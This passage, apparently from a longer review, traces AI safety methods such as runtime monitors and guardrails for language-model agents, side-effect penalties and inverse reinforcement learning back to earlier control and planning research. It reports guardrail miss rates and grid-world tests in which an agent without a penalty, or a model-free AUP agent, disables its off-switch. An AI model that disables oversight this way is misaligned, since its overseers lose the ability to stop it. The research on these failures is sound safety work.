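Language models now act as agents that run code, send messages and buy things. A common way to restrain one is to check each action against written rules just before the agent carries it out. Researchers at Singapore Management University posted AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, in 2025 and published it at a software-engineering conference in 2026. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The team reports that its rules prevented unsafe behaviour in more than 90 percent of cases with code-running agents.

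The principle dates back to at least 2000, when Fred Schneider described *security automata*, which watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break a policy. One of his examples was a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A company might give an email agent nearly the same rule today. Schneider, who had earlier worked with Bowen Alpern on safety and liveness, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. They can't make a program finish its task. Later researchers added monitors that could suppress or insert actions as well as halt the program.

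AgentSpec does not present this principle as new, and its title uses "runtime enforcement", the established name for the research that followed Schneider. It contributes a practical rule language that connects to the software that runs agents. Its users still need Schneider's theorem to know which rules are not worth trying to write.

A monitor that checks only the past and the next step works when stopping is harmless. No secret gets out if the email agent halts before it sends a message, but if the car's software halts while the car is moving at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the wall, the car keeps rolling and hits the wall. A designer can rely on halting only if it keeps the system inside the safe set.

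Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University solved this problem in the 1990s with the *Simplex architecture*. It runs a complex controller that nobody has fully verified alongside a simple one that engineers trust. A switching module gives control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its trusted controller brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the module has to switch 12.5 metres from the wall instead of 10 metres from it. The switching region is a safe set for that controller, so it is usually smaller than the largest possible safe set. Wang and colleagues describe a modern safety filter as a fallback policy, a monitor and a scheme for intervening, which closely matches Simplex.

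Pro2Guard, a later paper from the AgentSpec team, also from 2025, takes this approach too. It estimates from recorded runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability passes a threshold. Its protection depends on those estimates, whereas a security automaton needs no model of the program.

### A guardrail that looks ahead

In a 2024 paper, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed using safety filters in conversations. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. After the seemingly harmless advice to take a bowl, the child might put a metal one in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac model the conversation as a game whose state includes the world, the chatbot's internal state, and the person's beliefs and intentions. They want the filter to work for any conceivable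 behaviour by the person. They formulated the problem mathematically but left building the filter as a challenge for AI and control researchers.

A year later they helped produce a working version in simulation. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that existing guardrails for language models mostly flag and block outputs. An agent that refuses to steer a speeding car can cause an accident by doing nothing. Their guardrail, ReGuard, combines a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to failure with a fallback policy that supplies a better action.

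As in the car example, the safety value is the closest the system will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on. An agent that works with text doesn't receive exact positions and speeds, so Pandya and colleagues use the language model's internal encoding of what the agent has read and done as the state. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 1 billion parameters, to estimate the safety value of each action. At each step, the guardrail allows an action if its estimated value is positive and otherwise replaces it with an action of its own.

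In the main test, the models read a text description of a road and steered a simulated car around obstacles. The first row of the table is for a guardrail with access to the exact positions.

| Model at the wheel | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

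The general-purpose models were not trained for this task, and stronger ones have since come out, so their low scores are a weak comparison. In a more informative second experiment, Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. When the classifier stopped the simulation in time, the car avoided a crash but did not reach its goal. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, even one that drove well when it had control from the start. The classifier recognised state 4 but not state 3, so it often flagged danger too late for the car to steer away.

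The other results are less clear. In a shopping test, the agent had to keep a basket under $50 and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o without further training each succeeded with seven of only eight starting baskets, or 87.5 percent. In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a language model simulating a driver. It raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, but ReGuard's prompt already included which way to steer, so the test measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver.

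*From Refusal to Recovery* is a credited adaptation of earlier work. Pandya and colleagues take the definition of a safety filter from control theory, cite many works on reachability and barrier functions, and say what they have changed. This is unsurprising, since Bajcsy and Fisac both come from control. Their paper shows that people who know the older results can bring them into language-model research when they move into the field.

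### When the safe set is only an estimate

Nagumo's theorem and the four-state algorithm assume a correct model and an exact safe set. In ReGuard, a neural network estimates the safe set from examples, so their guarantees no longer apply. ReGuard's monitor overestimated what its fallback policy could do, and flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover.

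The training method may add to this. Because the basic equation for V has more than one solution, Pandya and colleagues use a discounted version that standard learning algorithms can solve. Discounting mixes the current distance from failure into the estimate of the future distance. The discounted value is never lower than the true value, so the only misclassification discounting can cause is treating doomed states as safe. The error shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

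Robots have the same problem. In 2026 Oh and colleagues tested learned filters on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while a second learned policy acted to make it fail. With no filter, the robot stayed safe in 16 percent of 50 trials. A filter that intervened only at the edge of the learned safe set raised this to 38 percent, although the theory guarantees 100 percent when the value function is exact. A barrier-style filter, which intervenes earlier and more gently, reached 100 percent. However, 50 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and the proof covers only the exact value function, not the learned one.

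A safety margin can recover part of the guarantee. If an engineer knows that the learned V is never more than 3 metres too high, the filter can intervene when V falls to 3 metres instead of zero and keep the car inside the true safe set, provided that its fallback brakes hard enough. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compute V for a landing rocket with six state variables, too many for the usual grid, and then used random samples to put a high-confidence bound on its error. Such a bound is weaker than a proof about every state, which would require verifying the network itself. It may also be less reliable in use, because a learner can drift towards the rare states that the filter misjudges, just as a language model can drift towards harms that a learned cost misses.

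The model of the world can be wrong as well. Fulton and Platzer describe a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. While they agree, the learner may choose only actions proved safe. When they disagree, the proof no longer applies, so the method lets the learner try any action and rewards it for returning to conditions that the model describes. In their experiments the learner usually returned quickly, but they don't claim any guarantee until then.

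For language-model agents, the designer also needs a way to measure harm. ReGuard learned from simulators that provided the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, and Pandya and colleagues list the need for such simulators as a limitation. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a conversation is to misleading someone. If a designer trains a filter on a substitute, such as another model's rating of each answer, the resulting safe set is based on that substitute rather than on the harm itself.

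## Side effects and irreversible actions

A designer has to specify which states are harmful before a safe set can be computed. If the designer forgets to mention a vase, the filter will let the robot knock it over. AI safety researchers call such damage a *side effect*, a change an agent makes to the world that its goal did not require. Planning researchers had described the problem and part of a solution in 1994.

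### Protecting what is on the list

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. It describes two imagined agents that carry out orders too literally. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

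They worked in *classical planning*, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. They added two kinds of condition to the goal. A *dont-disturb* condition applies at every step. For example, it might require that every file either still exists or is on tape. A plan satisfies this condition if no action makes it false for a file that met it at the start. The agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong, so if a user wants all of his files protected from other readers and one is already readable, the agent may leave that file alone. These conditions therefore never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

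A *restore* condition only has to hold at the end of the plan, and only where it doesn't conflict with the goal. For example, it might require the agent to recompress any file it uncompressed while working.

A dont-disturb condition takes priority over the agent's orders, but a restore condition does not. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting unsaved documents, a dont-disturb condition makes it refuse. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it goes ahead despite the restore condition. Weld and Etzioni followed Asimov in putting safety above orders, but they assumed that a user who gives a direct order cares more about the order than about tidiness.

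Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb condition. If an effect could break a condition, the planner has four options:

- *disavow*: accept the action because its effect was already true at the start
- *confront*: if the effect happens only in some circumstances, make sure those circumstances don't arise
- *evade*: add steps that keep the condition true after the action
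- *refuse*: drop the action and look for another way

Suppose the planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document. The file exists at the start, so the planner can't disavow the effect. The command always deletes the file, so the planner can't confront the effect either. It must either evade the problem by copying the file to tape first or refuse to use the command.

For restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal. It then adds a cleanup goal for each thing the plan disturbed and abandons any that it cannot meet. Weld and Etzioni found that this worked well in software and kitchens, where most actions have an inverse. They also pointed out that the first stage may choose a plan that leaves a permanent mess, even when another plan would achieve the goal without one.

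The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has a predictable result, and that nobody else changes anything. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged precursors of both conditions in earlier planning research. They called their paper "a call to arms" and ended it with a long list of open questions. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe later wrote a direct response to it.

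### The vase and the omelette

The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes the same kind of mistake as the disk agent, but Amodei and colleagues wanted a solution that needs no list of things to protect. One of their suggestions was to penalise change to the environment in general. They noted that the effect of this penalty depends on the baseline against which change is measured. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot will resist changes that people make. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, "nothing" needs a definition, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do damage.

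The 1994 conditions cannot replace such a penalty. Suppose a robot has to make an omelette and there is a vase in its path. If the designer puts vases and eggs under dont-disturb, the robot spares the vase but won't make the omelette. If she puts both under restore, the robot makes the omelette but may also break the vase by taking the shortest path, because the first stage of planning ignores restore conditions. She has to know in advance to put the vase under dont-disturb and the eggs under restore. Weld and Etzioni saw part of this difficulty. They wrote that an omelette requires broken eggs and that the question is how many, and they proposed that an agent should use as little of a valuable resource as possible. They did not develop the idea because finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan.

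### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also contrast a vase with an omelette, and they handle the difference with a trade-off. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures what the agent has made impossible, and β sets how much that counts.

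To define d, they let R(x; y) stand for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the two are the same, shrinks by a factor γ for each step the journey takes, and is 0 if the journey is impossible. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states y in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the robot can be in two places and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states, and let γ be 1 so that distance doesn't matter. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the two of the four states in which it is whole, so d is 0.5. With β at 10, the penalty is 5 points. That is more than the 1 point a shortcut is worth but less than the 50 points an omelette is worth, so the robot walks around the vase but still breaks eggs to make the omelette.

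A simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), captures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as one vase breaks, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability gives 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two, but each additional vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could help, but somebody would again have to specify what matters.

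"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" tested three baselines, the states against which side effects are measured, in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, and the discount factor γ was below 1, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

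The *stepwise inaction* baseline, the state that would have resulted had the agent skipped only its last action, avoided both failures. In a third test environment, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Every possible push was strictly irreversible, so the simpler measure failed with every baseline, while relative reachability led the agent to push the box to a spot where the agent could still move it.

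These results depend on help that a real robot would not have. The agent used a perfect simulator to work out the baseline. The researchers also chose β from eight values by checking a hidden score that already took the side effect into account, so the tuning relied on knowing what the agent should avoid. Inaction is also not always a harmless baseline. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent judged against that outcome would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

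### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured lost opportunities by goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

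R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for dusting vases and another is for delivering parcels, and the agent could collect 10 points of each if it did nothing now. Smashing the vase cuts the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The total change is 10 and the total under inaction is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.34. The agent is penalized because it can no longer dust the vase, even though nobody has told it that vases are valuable.

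The comparison with ∅ is called the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues introduced it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their paper, crediting Turner and colleagues. AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. Otherwise an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying switched on keeps every goal achievable.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds, each with its own unwanted effect. They normally used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards.

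| Unwanted effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Yes | No | No |
| Bumping into a person | Yes | No | No |
| Disabling the off-switch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | No | Yes | No |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | No | No | No |

Random rewards worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough. But the AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, and a version without a model disabled the off-switch. The relative reachability agent used the older inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their choices of baseline and penalty, so the table is weak evidence that tracking goals works better than tracking states.

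### Checking the references

Neither paper cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. Both cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so a careful reader could have found the 1994 work in that paper's reference list, but someone who searched for "side effects" would probably have missed a paper with "robotics" in its title.

Krakovna and colleagues do cite older control research on reachability, but they object that defining safe regions takes a lot of human input. Turner and colleagues cite Altman's book on constrained MDPs, but explain that they "may not assume we can specify all relevant constraints". The same objection applies to the 1994 conditions, which protect only what the designer names. So relative reachability and AUP are new results on an old problem, despite the missing citation.

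Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper could still have been useful to later researchers working on side effects. It measured disturbance against the state of the world when the agent receives its order, which is the starting-state baseline. This caused no trouble because the paper assumed that only the agent changes the world. But it also considered an agent that cleans up after everybody, and warned that the agent's tidying might conflict with what other people were trying to do, which is roughly the sushi failure. The vase failure can't occur in classical planning if the goal is to have the vase off the belt, because the goal must still hold at the end of the plan.

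Planning research on reversible actions is a closer match. Planning researchers call an action *undoable* if, wherever the agent takes it, some sequence of actions returns the agent to the state it was in before. Jana Koehler and Jörg Hoffmann studied the case where a single action is enough in 2000. In 2008 Eiter, Erdem and Faber introduced *reverse plans*, in which the same sequence undoes an action in every state where the agent can take it. They and others were mainly interested in dead ends, states from which the agent can't reach the goal, because only actions that the agent can't undo lead into them.

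In a predictable world where only the agent changes anything, and with γ at 1, the relative reachability penalty is zero exactly when the agent can undo its action. If it can return to the earlier state, it can still reach every state it could reach before. If it can't, it has lost at least that earlier state. On this point the two literatures have the same mathematical object. Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues cite none of the planning work, and took the idea of preserving reversibility from a 2012 machine-learning paper on safe exploration by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel. Their use of reversibility is at most a restatement of the planning work, but they went beyond that work by measuring how much an irreversible action destroys and by separating the agent's effects from everyone else's.

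The planning work might also have saved some computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is about 104 billion pairs for the delivery robot with 323,200 states. Planners try to determine whether an action is reversible from its description, without listing the states, but they had no practical method for the general case before 2016.

### Side effects return to planning

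In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) presented planning researchers with the side-effects problem that AI safety researchers had discussed in "Concrete Problems" and the papers that followed it. They wrote that incomplete goals seemed to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature".

They suspect this is because people usually write a planning problem by hand for one task. If the model has no symbol for a vase, no plan can break one within the model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in the position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that models learned from data will change this. The person who sets the goal will no longer know everything the model contains and will leave more unspecified. But a rich model may also include the vase, so the planner could protect it.

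The simplest definition in "Planning to Avoid Side Effects" counts any change to a fact that the goal does not require as a side effect. A plan has no side effects under this definition exactly when it satisfies Weld and Etzioni's restore condition for every fact and its negation. The definition is therefore a special case of theirs, which was published at the same conference 28 years earlier and which Klassen and colleagues do not cite. It duplicates earlier work more closely than anything in the two AI safety papers does.

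Their way of computing plans is better, however. They assign a penalty to each unrequested change, using a technique they credit to planning research from 2009, and search for the plan with the lowest total penalty. This removes the weakness Weld and Etzioni had admitted, that the first stage can commit to a plan whose side effects no later step can tidy up.

Klassen and colleagues also define harm by how a plan affects other agents. A plan has a *goal side effect* if it leaves another agent unable to reach a goal that the agent could reach before. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent's intended way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way exists.

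In the paper's example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, all three goals become unreachable. The truck can also clean up to three squares. If it cleans the best ones, only the wood remains out of reach, but the raccoon has to take a different path to the fountain from the one it had planned. This plan therefore has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

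Minimising change in general did not help the animals. It reduced unrequested changes from 17 to 13, but all three goals stayed blocked. In one other test problem, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly took more computation, and planning time for the truck rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

Considering other agents also corrects a gap in relative reachability and AUP, which in their basic forms protect only the agent's own abilities. A tall robot that leaves a tool on a high shelf can still use the tool, but shorter people can't. However, somebody then has to supply a list of the goals that others might have. Klassen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and suggest that future systems could learn these goals from data.

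Planning researchers had studied prohibitions. PDDL3, a version of the standard language for planning problems, lets a designer set conditions on the whole course of a plan. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues studied a simple case, where a formula must stay false throughout the plan, in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022). The paper appeared at the same conference as the truck example. Their planner learns during its search which states inevitably lead to a violation, much as a control engineer identifies doomed states.

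Such an *avoid condition* is nearly a dont-disturb condition. The two differ when the formula is already true at the start. No plan can then satisfy the avoid condition, while dont-disturb allows the existing violation and forbids new ones. Klassen and colleagues say that harms nobody wrote down have been overlooked, and they are largely right, because the 1994 paper also needed the harms to be listed.

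### Ranking the task against its side effects

Later researchers also faced Weld and Etzioni's question of whether an agent should put its orders or its surroundings first. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, put the task first but allow some *slack*. If the fastest way to push a box across a room takes 100 seconds, a slack of 15 percent lets the robot take up to 115 seconds to avoid dirtying a rug. Their agent learns which effects are bad from human feedback or its own exploration, so it doesn't need a list in advance.

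This ranking resembles that of restore conditions, which put carrying out the order ahead of cleaning up, although Weld and Etzioni set no limit on how long the cleanup could take. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply their ranking only to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They write that safety-critical effects may require changing the priorities, which would match the ranking of dont-disturb conditions. Their two-level ranking restates the one in the 1994 paper, which they do not cite, but the slack and the learned penalties are new.

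Their second approach changes the environment instead of the agent. In a driving simulation, for example, a person can fill potholes or lower the speed limit. Weld and Etzioni had observed that people make their surroundings easier to keep tidy, for instance by installing dishwashers, and credited the idea to a 1992 paper by Kristian Hammond and colleagues. The 2022 paper does not cite Hammond either.

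A survey by the same three researchers, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), calls the subject "an emerging research topic" and also omits Weld and Etzioni. It classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity and reversibility. Because most experiments used toy worlds, the researchers began a public collection of real cases, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house.

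Planning researchers had themselves lost track of Weld and Etzioni's result, so the neglect wasn't only due to AI safety researchers failing to read planning papers. "Concrete Problems", a machine-learning paper, cites Weld and Etzioni, while "Planning to Avoid Side Effects", written for planners, does not. AI safety research brought the problem back to the planning field with better tools.

Both lines of research continued in 2026. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extended reversibility from single actions to templates such as "compress any file", which a planner needs when the objects it will act on aren't known in advance. They found that some of the resulting questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

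*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP. It allows other measures of an action's impact and adjusts λ while the agent works, whereas Turner and colleagues fixed λ beforehand. It does this with *conformal* methods, statistical techniques that tune a threshold from observed errors, and obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. In the standard online version, the threshold tightens after an error and loosens otherwise, much as Borkar's algorithm adjusts its penalty weight. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but somebody still has to recognise an undesirable outcome when it happens.

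## Inferring what people want and accepting correction

Every method for avoiding side effects still needs someone to say which outcomes are bad, and Weld and Etzioni's conditions require a whole list of them. A machine could instead infer what people want by watching them, and let them overrule it when it guesses wrong. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and several co-authors developed versions of both ideas between 1998 and 2016 that became central to AI safety. In the early 1960s, control theorists had already asked how to recover an objective from behaviour, and by 2000 AI researchers were running office assistants that decided when to hand a choice back to a person.

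### Working backwards from a controller

Control engineers normally choose an objective and compute the best controller for it. In *inverse optimal control* they start with the controller and look for objectives that would make it the best. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller is optimal for some *quadratic* cost, which adds up squared errors and squared effort over time.

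Suppose a robot's heading error x grows on its own, so that dx/dt = x + u, where u is the steering correction. The controller sets u = −kx, and the cost is the total over time of qx² + u², where q is the weight on errors. The best controller for a given q has k = 1 + √(1 + q), so q = k² − 2k. A controller with k = 3 is therefore optimal when q = 3. A controller with k = 1.5 also brings the error to zero, but no sensible cost of this form makes it optimal, because q would have to be −0.75, which would reward errors.

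Kalman's general answer covers linear systems with one control input and a fully measurable state. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) summarises it as showing that a control law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

Even when a suitable cost function exists, it is not unique. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best controller unchanged. For a cart that starts at distance x₀ from its target and ends at rest there, so does adding any multiple of position times velocity to the cost function. The total of that product over the trip is always −x₀²/2, whatever route the cart takes.

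In their report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the method to people. They asked what a human operator is optimising if he steers optimally. They pointed out that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function, so they limited the search to costs that an engineer would find reasonable. Their results were inconclusive. Control theorists continued to work on the problem, and *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory* (Casti, 1974) extended it beyond the linear case.

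### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the same question for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, takes the states, actions, transition probabilities and observed behaviour, and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward from state s under the observed policy π. If rewards depend only on the state, π is optimal exactly when

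Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and action a. In words, no single change of action leads to better prospects.

For example, a robot can be in a hall or at a charger, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other place. An observer sees that it always goes to the charger and stays there. If a step in the hall earns h and a step at the charger earns c, this behaviour is optimal whenever c is at least h. Rewards of h = 0 and c = 1 fit, and so do −5 and −4. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every policy is then optimal.

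Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 for the hall and 1 for the charger. This is convenient, but the behaviour is no evidence that the preference is so strong.

The ambiguity matters when the surroundings change. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot loses 5 points by making the trip to the charger. With h = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the future rewards at the charger are worth 9c. A robot with c = 1 would still make the trip, but one with c = 0.1 would stay in the hall, even though both behaved identically when the floor was dry.

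Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert at the same task without knowing the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, two policies with the same expected feature totals have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm therefore looks for a policy whose feature totals are close to the expert's, and it may not recover the true reward in the process.

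Recovering the reward itself takes more varied evidence. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for agents whose choices are partly random in a specified way, behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. The wet floor shows why a second environment helps, because if a robot crosses it, c must be at least 5/9.

People also make mistakes, so an algorithm needs a model of how their behaviour relates to their preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a wrong model as a separate problem from ambiguity. More data can't fix a wrong model. For example, if the model assumes that people never forget things, the algorithm will infer that a man who leaves without his umbrella wants to get wet.

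Reward models for language models, such as those in Safe RLHF, learn from comparisons between answers instead. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts an even split. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt still makes no difference. Scores of 3 and 1 predict that 88 percent of people will prefer the first answer, and so do scores of 103 and 101.

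### How much of this Kalman had done

Ng and Russell's main results are new, though the problem is old. Kalman's theorem covers linear systems with quadratic costs, while theirs describes every reward under which a given policy is optimal in a finite MDP, so theirs does not duplicate his. They also gave methods for large state spaces and for behaviour seen only in samples. Bellman and Kalaba asked a question closer to Ng and Russell's, about dynamic programming in general, but answered it only for simple cases.

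The warning that many objectives fit the same behaviour is older than its usual citation. Cao and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Russell, but Obermayer and Muckler made the point about control systems in 1965. Abbeel and Ng cite Manne's 1960 paper on linear programming and a 1984 study of human movement, but not Kalman. Researchers later connected the fields explicitly. In *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning* (2020), Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi reviewed the history of both fields for a control journal and still saw a gap in the literature to fill.

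Economists had their own version of inverse reinforcement learning, called *dynamic discrete choice*, which estimates preferences from a series of decisions. In 2021 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning With Explicit Policy Estimates* reported "previously unknown connections" between the economists' methods and machine learning's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, brings the two together as ways of inferring preferences and beliefs from human behaviour.

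### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistant has to act before it knows exactly what a person wants. Planners can model this as a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see part of the state. The agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possibility, which it updates after each observation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005), an early application, used POMDPs to guide people through washing their hands. Professional caregivers rated the resulting policies as useful.

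*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) gave a general version in which the hidden part of the state is the person's goal. The assistant watches what the person does and chooses helpful actions that keep the overall cost low.

Suppose she is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen or the archive. She turns left nine times in ten when she wants the kitchen and twice in ten when she wants the archive. If the assistant sees her turn left, the probability that she wants the kitchen rises from 50 to 82 percent. Opening the kitchen door saves her 10 seconds if the guess is right and delays her by 30 if it is wrong. Opening it before she turns would therefore delay her by 10 seconds on average, while opening it after she turns left would save her an average of 2.7 seconds.

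In a longer paper with the same title, Fern and colleagues (2014) called such problems *hidden-goal MDPs*. They proved that choosing the best action is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable result, so no known algorithm can solve all such problems quickly.

### A person who teaches

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models assistance as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a belief about θ and learns more from the human's actions.

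In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, while making one of each would be worth 1.00. But a robot that took two staples at face value would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot interprets her choice that way.

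Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it would infer the wrong preferences from her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than demonstrations that only maximized it. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows that teaching can help but not that real users teach this way.

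Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a POMDP using a result they credit to three control theorists, Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis. An imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step it gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible θ, and gives the robot an action. The POMDP's hidden state is the state of the world together with θ.

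The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With 3 human actions and 10 values of θ, the coordinator has 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational. The control researcher Jaime Fisac was a co-author.

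The 2016 paper cites Fern and colleagues' 2014 paper and describes the hidden-goal model as a special case in which θ names a goal. It identifies the main difference as how the person is modelled. Fern and colleagues treat her as part of the environment, so her behaviour follows a fixed pattern that the assistant learns to interpret. In the cooperative game, she chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. If her policy is fixed in advance, the difference disappears and the robot again faces a POMDP with a hidden objective.

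Cooperative IRL is therefore a credited adaptation of the assistance model, and its analysis of teaching is a new result. That result depends on the stronger assumption that both players will coordinate, as the best solution requires, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the solution. They do not cite Kalman, though the paper opens with a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

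The two groups later worked together as well. Prasad Tadepalli, a co-author of both assistance papers, wrote "Conservative Agency" with Hadfield-Menell and Alexander Turner.

### Deciding when to ask

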